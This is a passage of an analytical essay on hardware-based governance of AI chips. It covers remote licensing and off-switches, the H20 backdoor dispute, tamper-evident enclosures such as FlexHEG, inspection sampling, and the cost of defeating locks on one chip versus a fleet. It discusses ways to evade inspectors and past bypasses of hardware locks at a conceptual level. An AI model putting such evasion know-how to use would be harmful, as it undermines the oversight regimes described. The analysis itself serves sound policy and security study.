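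These results support Petrie's claim that the circuitry can be small. They do not test the rest of the argument, because Forzani's switch is a single module that acts only when it receives a command and checks commands with a secret key stored on the chip.

New York University Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* describes a processor, manufactured in Singapore, that hangs until someone loads a secret key into its memory. This was meant to stop anyone who obtained the design or the finished chip from copying it. The project shows that a real chip can be made to depend on a key. However, the user has to be given that key, and the published description does not mention any permission that expires.

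New hardware will take years to reach most data centres, so for now the third premise depends on firmware that uses a single root of trust.

### Who holds the authorising key

A working off-switch would give whoever controls the authorising key power over every chip that accepts it. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, no one could issue licences, and each chip would stop permanently once it had used up its allowance.

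Wiring the public key into the circuits prevents an owner from replacing it, but it also prevents the authoriser from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen. If the public key is stored in firmware instead, an update can replace it, but owners who benefit from the stolen key would have a strong incentive to refuse the update.

Petrie recommends keeping the authorising key in specialised security hardware, with encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes permanent loss of the key less likely but gives a thief another target. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were lost or stolen.

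Several authorities could also share control. In the firmware paper, Petrie gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. If there were six, four would have to sign, so a thief would need to compromise four. But any three that refused to sign or lost their keys could stop every chip. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of such schemes. A government could also withhold its signature over a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

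Petrie advises against letting chipmakers decide on licences, because they might approve too readily to avoid bad publicity, but does not say who should decide instead. Ansari sees the question of who decides as the main obstacle to remote disablement and considers the idea politically speculative. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold the power, and importing countries would resist it. Nuclear inspection is an imperfect precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

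### The H20 dispute

China raised this fear in July 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such switch. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Tang (2025), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

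Nvidia denied the charge the same day, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., followed with a longer reply. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The reply addressed Washington as much as Beijing, because some American policymakers wanted off-switches, although the Chip Security Act did not require them.

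Reber argued mainly that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Reber also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

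The point about a single failure applies fully to a licence scheme with one authorising key, and less to one that needs several signatures. Other parts of the reply address something other than the proposed licences. Reber objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but an owner who has to fetch a new licence every few days knows about the control. Reber also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs, whereas CNAS proposed licences mainly for specialised data-centre chips.

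No public evidence has emerged that the H20 contained an off-switch. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) argued, much as Petrie did, that a shutdown command would have trouble reaching a chip in a shielded, disconnected building, so a dependable switch would need regular "stay alive" messages, which would be obvious. Customers would indeed discover a secret licence requirement the first time they ran a chip offline for long enough. A hidden trigger is harder to rule out, because customers cannot fully inspect Nvidia's firmware.

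Both sides could also have been partly right, since Nvidia may have built no off-switch but still have been able to add one. The H20 is from the same generation as the H100, which Petrie thought could support licences within a year through an update signed by Nvidia. A customer could refuse that update, but would then miss the security fixes that came with it.

Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter in China. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The report does not establish how much fear of an off-switch contributed to the notices.

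A chip with a declared off-switch would presumably meet more resistance than one whose maker denied that it had one. Petrie and colleagues have proposed giving a group of governments joint control over licences, which could reassure the members of a treaty. Shared control would do little for export controls, because the United States would be unlikely to share it with the country it was trying to keep the chips from.

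## Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and inspection

An off-switch does not help if the chip's owner can disconnect it and nobody finds out. The fourth premise of on-chip governance is that the chip's design prevents tampering, or someone notices it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three properties that could help:

- Tamper-resistant hardware costs more to alter than some attackers can afford, though not all of them.
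- Tamper-evident hardware does not stop an attacker, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has altered it.
- Tamper-responding hardware detects an attack and reacts, for example by erasing its keys.

Hardware is "tamper-proof" in this sense if no relevant attacker has the means to alter it. The same device could therefore be tamper-proof against a reseller but only tamper-resistant against a state.

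A device can have one of these properties without the others. A good lock resists entry, but someone who picks it can lock it again and leave no visible trace. A paper seal across a door does little to resist entry but shows that it happened. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* defines a seal as a device that records entry and need not resist it. Early hardware security modules, the boxes in which banks kept the keys that protect customers' PINs, are an example of tamper response alone. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how opening the lid tripped a switch that cut the power to the key memory. The lid was easy to open, and once staff had reloaded the keys, the module presumably looked much as it had before.

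A verifier relying on tamper resistance has to estimate correctly what an attack costs, which defenders of server memory failed to do before TEE.fail. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, knows what an untouched one looks like, and can act on what they find. Tamper response doesn't require an inspection, but it fails if the attacker defeats the sensor first. The sensor also needs power at all times, including while the chip is being shipped to the customer.

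### The IBM 4758

The best-documented tamper-responding enclosure is that of the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s. The module was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it.

The processor and key memory sit at the centre of the module, inside solid aluminium shielding that blocks electromagnetic signals. A filter on the power supply keeps the module's power use from revealing what it is computing. Around the shielding is a plastic membrane containing four overlapping zigzag conductors. The membrane is surrounded by a block of chemically similar plastic, so someone cutting inwards has difficulty finding the conductors. If the cut breaks one, a sensing circuit detects the break and the module erases its keys.

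Most of these layers were added in response to an attack on an earlier product. A maintenance engineer could disable a module's sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, so designers separated the parts that need servicing from a sealed core. Attackers then got through the sealing material, so IBM ran fine wires through it. Patient attackers could expose and bypass those wires, so designers introduced the membrane. Keys were also hard to erase. In one module that had used the same keys for years, about 90 per cent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when the power came on.

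The 4758 resisted physical attack unusually well. Anderson writes, "We never figured out how to attack the hardware." But he and Mike Bond found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could make the module reveal PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands, without opening the enclosure or triggering its sensors. A governance module that accepts licences and updates from its owner's computer would be at risk from the same kind of software flaw.

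The sensors also caused trouble for honest owners. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and a module that treats freezing as an attack may destroy its keys on the way to the customer. Anderson's team bought some modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived.

A strong university team tried for five years to break the 4758 and failed, which is better evidence than most security products have. This does not show what a state laboratory could do, and the 4758 was much easier to enclose than an AI accelerator.

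### FlexHEG

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put an enclosure of this kind around AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The enclosure would hold the accelerator and a guarantee processor. This processor, a small computer with a published design, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the instructions and data going in and out.

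A limit on the size of a training run might work like this:

1. Each guarantee processor records the operations that its own accelerator performs.
2. The processors exchange signed messages, so that they can add up the work of the whole cluster without counting anything twice.
3. They produce a signed statement that the run used fewer than a given number of operations. The statement reveals neither the exact number nor anything about the model.
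4. If the chips' rules include a limit, the processors can also refuse to continue once the run reaches it.

This would fill a gap in ordinary attestation, which covers a chip and its firmware but not the run the chip contributes to. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer a version in which all data must pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The verifier then needs to trust much less of the accelerator itself. However, the processor has access only to the computation, so it cannot determine whether someone using a model to search for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them.

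When the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. In the 2024 version of the design, an intrusion also permanently disabled the accelerator, but the 2025 version makes that optional.

The choice matters more for AI chips than for a bank's security module, where erasing the keys is enough to defeat a thief who wants them. Someone who breaks into an AI chip may only want it to compute, which it can do without a signing key. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what chips have done. To guarantee what chips will do, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the enclosure.

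A gentler option is to encrypt the accelerator's firmware with a key derived from the enclosure's physical properties, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. Damage to the walls changes the key, so the firmware can't be decrypted. This works without a battery. But many chips share the same firmware, so Petrie and Aarne point out that a capable attacker would need to obtain it only once, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer.

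Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Physical protection might at first be minimal, or consist mainly of locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. Petrie and Aarne write that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they could not estimate what such an attack would cost per device. Resistance to state attackers is therefore still a research goal, and a treaty could not rely on it today.

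Rival governments would accept FlexHEG only if they could examine the whole design, so its enclosure could not rely on secrecy. Makers of the best commercial enclosures publish little about theirs, probably because secrecy makes an attacker's work harder. States that took part in the design could also try to introduce a subtle weakness, such as a wall that a particular kind of laser can get through.

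### Heat, cabling, repair and cost

The 4758 could sit in a block of plastic, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through whatever surrounds the chip. If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it goes outside the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air holes with a metal foam that blocks any straight path inwards, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop and passing its heat through the protective layer.

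Data also has to cross the enclosure wall, and any data that leaves needs encryption. An H100 exchanges about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, although dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would keep the fastest links inside, where they would not need encryption.

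But larger enclosures are harder to repair. Suppose each accelerator has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. In a sealed rack of 72, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99<sup>72</sup> ≈ 52 per cent

Opening the rack for repairs would give an attacker the same opportunity that the banks' maintenance engineers had. The builder could instead include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. This works well in racks where every chip connects to central switches, but less well in Google's grid layouts, where the network has to route data around a dead chip.

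False alarms also add up across a large fleet. If each chip has its own enclosure, and each enclosure's sensor goes off wrongly once in 100 years on average, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. An operator might tolerate this if each alarm meant a visit from a technician, but would find it much harder to accept if each one destroyed a working accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an acceptable increase in cost would be 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required the enclosure, and 20 per cent with strong political support. They recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing accelerators. They think this could be ready in one to three years, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They expect a version built into new accelerators to take longer,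 with an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work until such chips displace the others in frontier AI development.

### Prototypes and tests

Published tests so far cover only pieces of such an enclosure. In 2024, the FlexHEG project began building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. Petrie and colleagues said at the time that it was not intended to meet all of the design's security requirements.

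The most relevant sensor work uses radio waves. Two antennas inside a server monitor how signals travel between them, and a small physical change inside the server alters those signals. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that earlier tests on an entire server detected needles less than a millimetre thick, though Petrie and Aarne note that those tests used only metal probes. A sensor like this might detect someone attaching a device to the memory, as TEE.fail's researchers did. The paper adds a programmable surface that alters how the waves reflect, which made detection more sensitive and robust. It also warns that an attacker could try to manipulate the radio signals or build a copy of the server to practise on.

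*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk, reported eight attempts to destroy a GPU with explosive charges, as a possible response to tampering. The attempts used several arrangements. Four destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and three had little effect or an unclear result. The talk's summary calls the approach reliable, but these results support only the claim that some of the arrangements can work. The trials did not include an intrusion sensor, so they do not show that the charge would go off in time. The hazards of explosives would also complicate shipping and repair.

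The company TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents "nanometer modifications" to AI chips and stops attackers from disabling governance mechanisms. The post describes the company's aims but gives no test results, so it is not evidence that the enclosure works. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing tamper protections had not been extensively tested on the kind of chips that train AI. Later trials have narrowed that gap only slightly.

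### How many chips to inspect

With tamper evidence, an inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a share *p* of the fleet has been altered and the inspector draws *n* chips at random, the chance of drawing at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner has altered 1 per cent of the chips and the inspector draws 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 chips are enough for a data centre with 100,000.

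An inspector may draw an altered chip and fail to notice the alteration. If the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of recognising each altered chip, the effective share of altered chips falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of detection with a sample of 300 falls to 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 78 per cent. Doubling the sample to 600 brings the chance back to about 95 per cent.

| Share of chips altered | Chips drawn | Detection if the inspector notices every alteration | Detection if the inspector notices half |
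|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

The last column assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent, which probably overstates the chance of detection. An owner who has found a good way to hide an alteration will use it on every chip. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector's method cannot detect that alteration, the overall chance of detection with a sample of 300 chips is about 48 per cent, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50 per cent. Inspectors would do better to examine some chips by other methods, including taking a few apart.

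The table also shows how much the chance of detection depends on the number of chips the owner needs to alter. Someone who wants to run 10,000 chips without licences has to alter a large part of the fleet, and random inspection is very likely to catch them. Other aims require altering far fewer chips. Opening one chip may be enough to steal a model, and O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few altered chips could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, so that the clusters train one large model together.

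An owner can also keep the altered chips out of the sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered and the owner reports exactly those as lost, broken or away for repair, the inspector will find nothing wrong with the rest. Petrie and Aarne expect cheats to alter only as many chips as they could plausibly explain in this way. The explanation is often plausible because AI hardware fails frequently. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems.

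Inspectors can fix this by sampling from a registry of every chip the owner has received, rather than a list of chips in the building, and treating a missing chip as a finding. If 1,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include about three of them. Honest owners will also have some missing chips, so the rules would need to specify how many are normal and require owners to keep broken chips for examination. Sampling still cannot detect chips that were never registered.

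### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Ansari uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for relying on evidence. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) explains that, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to accept IAEA safeguards. A government that benefits from the treaty has a reason not to cheat if it expects to be caught, and the same could be true of an agreement on AI chips.

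The nuclear experience with seals is less encouraging. A Los Alamos team, led for many years by Roger Johnston, tested seals by trying to open and reclose them without detection. *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001) concluded that most seals then in use appeared "highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks", though better seals, or better use of them, could change this. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 seals beyond those in the team's earlier study. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) judged that seals and standard encryption do not adequately protect monitoring data in international safeguards.

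These tests show that a seal's maker is a poor judge of its strength. They are about two decades old and none involved AI hardware, so they do not establish that a modern seal on a server would fail. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues recommended deliberately attacking safeguards to find their weaknesses. A regulator could require this before approving an enclosure for AI chips.

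Inspection can still be useful when seals are weak. Los Alamos National Laboratory said when publicising the team's work that defeating one seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed. The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material, takes environmental samples and uses surveillance and satellite images. Petrie and Aarne make a similar argument about data centres, where an attacker might defeat one seal but would struggle to open thousands of servers in front of cameras without anyone noticing. This is persuasive as long as the inspectors control the recordings, because the cameras add little if the owner controls them.

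A more serious objection is that the evidence may come too late or have no consequences. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that even nuclear safeguards cannot be relied on to react quickly enough to a diversion, and that governments do not agree on how to handle violators. AI could leave less time to react, since Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, which would fit between two quarterly inspections. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it to another country, and finding the altered chips afterwards would not undo that.

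Petrie and colleagues have tried to work out when a state would keep to an agreement anyway. In their model, the agreement is stable if detection is quick enough that a cheat would have no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, if the parties see at least a 10 per cent chance that an uncoordinated race ends in catastrophe, and if they do not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A simple calculation shows why these figures go together. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe nothing, then cheating is worth

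0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

This is almost exactly the value of staying in the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81. The conclusion depends on what governments believe. A government that sees little danger in a race, or a great prize in winning it, would not be deterred.

A state that expels the inspectors can break seals openly and work on its chips for as long as it likes. As with smuggled chips, only tamper resistance or a response inside the chip could still stop it. An enclosure that disables the accelerator would be most valuable in this case, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat it.

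## Breaking one chip and breaking a whole fleet

A laboratory that defeats an enclosure or an off-switch has unlocked one chip, but training a frontier model takes thousands. The fifth premise of on-chip governance is that the cost of defeating a mechanism rises with the number of chips. That depends on how the attacker's spending is split between finding the attack and repeating it on each chip.

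Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding an attack, including the researchers' time, their equipment and the chips they ruin while learning. Let *v* be the cost of applying the finished attack to one more chip. For an attacker who unlocks *N* chips, the cost of each is

*F*/*N* + *v*

Two hypothetical attacks on 10,000 chips show how much the split between one-time and per-chip costs matters. In the first, a team spends $10 million finding a flaw that all the chips share, then $100 per chip exploiting it. In the second, a team spends only $1 million developing a method, but the method requires $20,000 of laboratory work on each chip.

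Shared flaw: $10 million ÷ 10,000 + $100 = $1,100 a chip

Laboratory work: $1 million ÷ 10,000 + $20,000 = $20,100 a chip

An H100 costs roughly $30,000. Exploiting the shared flaw adds about 4 per cent to that, which would deter almost nobody. The laboratory work adds two-thirds, enough that many buyers would look for an older chip without a lock instead.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip, shared flaw | Cost per chip, laboratory work |
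|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,100 | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,100 | $21,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $20,100 |
| 450,000 | $122 | $20,002 |

The last row uses the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Laboratory work is cheaper only for someone who wants fewer than about 450 chips. A security test that stopped at the first unlocked chip would wrongly rank the design with the shared flaw as more secure, because unlocking one chip costs about $10 million through that flaw and about $1 million in the laboratory.

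The clandestine project that Petrie designs against has $1 billion for 10,000 chips, or $100,000 a chip. The laboratory method would cost it $201 million in total, so expensive alterations do not by themselves put a fleet out of reach. Ruined chips might. If the work destroys half of the chips, the project has to buy and treat 20,000 to end up with 10,000:

20,000 × ($30,000 + $20,000) = $1 billion

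Time is another limit. If each alteration took one machine a week, 10,000 alterations would keep 192 machines busy for a year. A secret project would have trouble buying and staffing that many.

### Keys, flaws and alterations

Someone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign a licence in a fraction of a second, so *v* is close to zero for every chip that accepts the key. *F* is the cost of stealing the key through burglary, bribery or a network break-in, and it does not depend on how well the chip resists lasers and probes.

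An attacker who extracts a device key from one chip can also sign unlimited statements, but all of them in that chip's name. One stolen key is therefore enough to break a whole fleet only if the verifier accepts statements from any genuine chip, as some of the services in the TEE.fail tests did.

A flaw in unchangeable start-up code exists in every chip with that version of the code, but it leads to a class break only if exploiting it is cheap. Shen and Qin needed only software to attack AMD's Milan processors, so an owner could repeat the attack across a data centre for little more than the cost of an administrator's time. Repeating an attack that requires physically disturbing each chip costs more, though perhaps not much more once the attacker has automated the work.

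The fifth premise describes alterations that an attacker must repeat on each chip. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to force attackers to do this. Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, whereas a single enclosed processor is easier to harden but becomes a single point of failure.

Both *F* and *v* change after the first attack. The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* reports that researchers reverse-engineered the remote keys of cars and the resulting class breaks noticeably increased car theft. Reverse engineering the Mifare contactless card similarly compromised many building locks and transport tickets. The chapter also notes that in 1991 IBM reserved its top category of attacker for "funded organizations" with the most advanced tools, but university teams now belong in that category and clever outsiders rent the equipment.

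### When revocation helps

Revocation means telling verifiers to stop accepting a key. The manufacturer publishes a list of withdrawn certificates, and a verifier checks the list before trusting a report. If every chip has its own device key and somebody notices that one has leaked, revoking it removes only that chip from service. The attacker then has to extract another key and pay *v* again. Revocation can therefore turn a class break back into a local one.

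Someone has to notice that a key has leaked before anyone can respond. A key has obviously leaked if it is used in two distant cities within the same second, or to attest for a thousand servers. A verifier has much less evidence of a leak if an attacker uses each stolen key sparingly, for one server in one place.

Manufacturers can also revoke old firmware. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's earlier server processors signed reports with a key that never changed, so an attacker who extracted it through old firmware could also forge reports for new firmware, and updates could not fix this. AMD's later processors use a different key for each version, so AMD could fix flaws in the firmware or the processor's internal code by releasing updates with higher version numbers, and verifiers could reject anything older. This works as long as the flaw lies above the root of trust, because verifiers can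 then still confirm that a chip has been repaired.

Stealing Milan's root seeds removes that proof. Each processor has its own seed, so the attacker must repeat the attack on every machine, but a verifier cannot tell which machines have been attacked. Suppose owners have extracted the seeds of 1,000 processors out of 100,000. The verifier can accept all 100,000, including the 1,000 whose owners could forge attestations, or reject them all and cut off 99,000 uncompromised machines. Shen and Qin's remedies include write protection for the fuses that hold the seed, which requires new hardware.

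A stolen authorising key is even harder to revoke, because the chip itself checks whether a licence is valid, and a chip without an internet connection can't look up a list of revoked keys.

Petrie's separate authorising keys for each batch of chips would at least raise the attacker's cost per chip. If stealing a key costs $10 million, the attacker pays $10,000 per chip for a batch of 1,000, compared with $1,000 per chip for a batch of 10,000. This benefit disappears if the authoriser keeps all the keys in one building, because the attacker may then get every key in a single theft.

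Revocation also affects only owners who need something from the verifier. A smuggler whose chips never report to anyone is unaffected, unless the chips need fresh licences and the authoriser stops issuing them.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Other companies have tried to lock chips against their owners, with widely varying results. Nvidia ran the closest commercial experiment. In February 2021, it began selling graphics cards that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It wanted to leave more cards for gamers and move miners to a separate product line.

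Nvidia caused the first full bypass of its mining limiter by accidentally publishing the wrong driver, which gave everyone full speed until the company withdrew it, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. A mining program later recovered about 70 per cent of full performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes another program that used the other 30 per cent to mine a second currency at the same time.

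In May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on many cards. One high-end model mined about a third faster than with the earlier bypass, although some owners of other cards reported no improvement. Nvidia's newest version of the limiter lasted only a little longer, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that it was 90 per cent unlocked. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, reported that miners had partly or fully circumvented all three versions by 19 May.

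The limiter lasted about 15 months, and nobody had to open a card to defeat it. NiceHash paid *F*, after which everyone else only had to download the software.

This is a poor guide to how well a signed operating licence would work. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other work, so programmers could keep changing their software until the limiter misclassified it. A licence that stops all computing doesn't need to make that distinction. The limiter is much more comparable to a rule that would let a chip run finished models at full speed but slow it down when training a large one.

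### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, is the strongest example of hardware security that lasted. In March 2026, Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) covered a successful attack that the researcher Markus Gaasedelen had presented at a security conference. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, though someone may have breached them earlier without disclosing it.

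Gaasedelen induced two faults in the start-up code of the console's security processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that this code is only about 19 kilobytes long and had been heavily reviewed. Each fault succeeded roughly once in 100 attempts, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000. Finding the right conditions took millions of runs. The attack gave complete control of the security processor and made it possible to decrypt all of the console's firmware.

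Microsoft cannot patch code that is fixed in silicon. However, the attack affects only early versions of the Xbox One, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

That judgement depends on what the device is worth. A machine can make the 10,000 attempts unsupervised. If each took five seconds, success would take about 14 hours on average. Few people would go to that trouble for an old console, but it would be a small effort for a $30,000 accelerator. Other researchers can also study the decrypted firmware, so an attack that is slow to repeat can make a faster one easier to find.

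Weak motives may also help explain why the lock lasted 12 years. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to break the lock than they had with earlier consoles.

### The Raspberry Pi challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British company known for inexpensive computers, offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the permanent memory of its RP2350 chip. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. It costs about a dollar and has circuits meant to detect induced faults. In its announcement, *Can you hack our new chip*, the company conceded that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources".

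Nobody claimed the prize in the first month of Raspberry Pi's contest to break its chip. The company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entries succeeded, all using physical access, and that a team the company had hired found another weakness. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) estimates that someone could repeat one of the winning attacks with well under $1,000 of equipment.

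*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes five attacks that broke the secure start-up of a locked chip despite its dedicated countermeasures. Finding these attacks took far more time than money. One winner, Marius Muench, described a project of several months with many dead ends. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its fault detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost.

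Fixing the start-up code required a new version of the chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced this version in July 2025, when the company had already sold more than half a million boards in the product line. The new version did not fix one weakness. An attacker can still partly read the memory with an ion beam, though the method is slow and expensive. Raspberry Pi planned to advise customers to store their secrets in a form that would make such a partial reading less useful.

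In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team of a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, broke the revised chip too. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the team recovered a secret from the chip with its fault detectors at their most sensitive. The attack required destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. The increase in cost from under $1,000 suggests that the redesign helped, but somebody may find a cheaper method.

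The chip's encryption code has lasted longer. A second challenge offered $20,000 for recovering a key from it by measuring power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* says that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off one of the defences to make the task easier. It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. A reader commented that the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills. That is a reasonable concern about all such contests, since unlocking 10,000 accelerators could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

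| Lock | How long it held in public | What failed | What repeating the attack takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter | About 15 months until software bypassed most of it | Recognition of mining | A download |
| Xbox One | About 12 years | Start-up code, under induced faults | Physical work on each early console |
| RP2350, original version | Less than 5 months | Start-up code, memory and fault detection | Physical access to each chip, with cheap equipment for one attack |
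| RP2350, revised version | About 14 months | The block on debugging access | Destructive preparation of each chip in a well-equipped laboratory |

An attacker has to repeat a physical attack on each RP2350 only if each chip holds a different secret. If a manufacturer put the same decryption key in every unit of a product, an attacker could destroy one unit to extract the key, then use it on all the others.

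### How AI accelerators differ

Price is the most important difference. An attack that costs $5,000 a chip isn't worth carrying out on a microcontroller or a console, but it would add only a sixth to the price of an accelerator. Accelerator buyers are also richer. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators is worth about $300 million, so its owner could reasonably spend tens of millions on *F*.

Other differences favour the defender. Large numbers of private owners could attack the locks on these devices, whereas accelerators run in big clusters that inspectors can visit. Accelerators also go out of date sooner. A lock that held for as long as the Xbox One's would last several times longer than the chip stays valuable, but one that held for only 15 months would not last long enough.

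Training also requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. A hobbyist can restart a console until an attack succeeds, but if the effect lasts only until the power goes off, a cluster operator has to repeat the attack on every affected chip after every restart. Hardware failures in large clusters force restarts often enough to make this a real burden.

### Whether AI is making attacks cheaper to find

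Much of *F* is skilled labour, as Muench's months of work show, and AI can now do some of that labour. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, though it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

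According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage charges. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in HAWK's branch of cryptography. The attack roughly halves the strength of the keys, measured in bits. For a small version of HAWK, the work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>:

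2<sup>64</sup> ÷ 2<sup>38</sup> = 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million times less work

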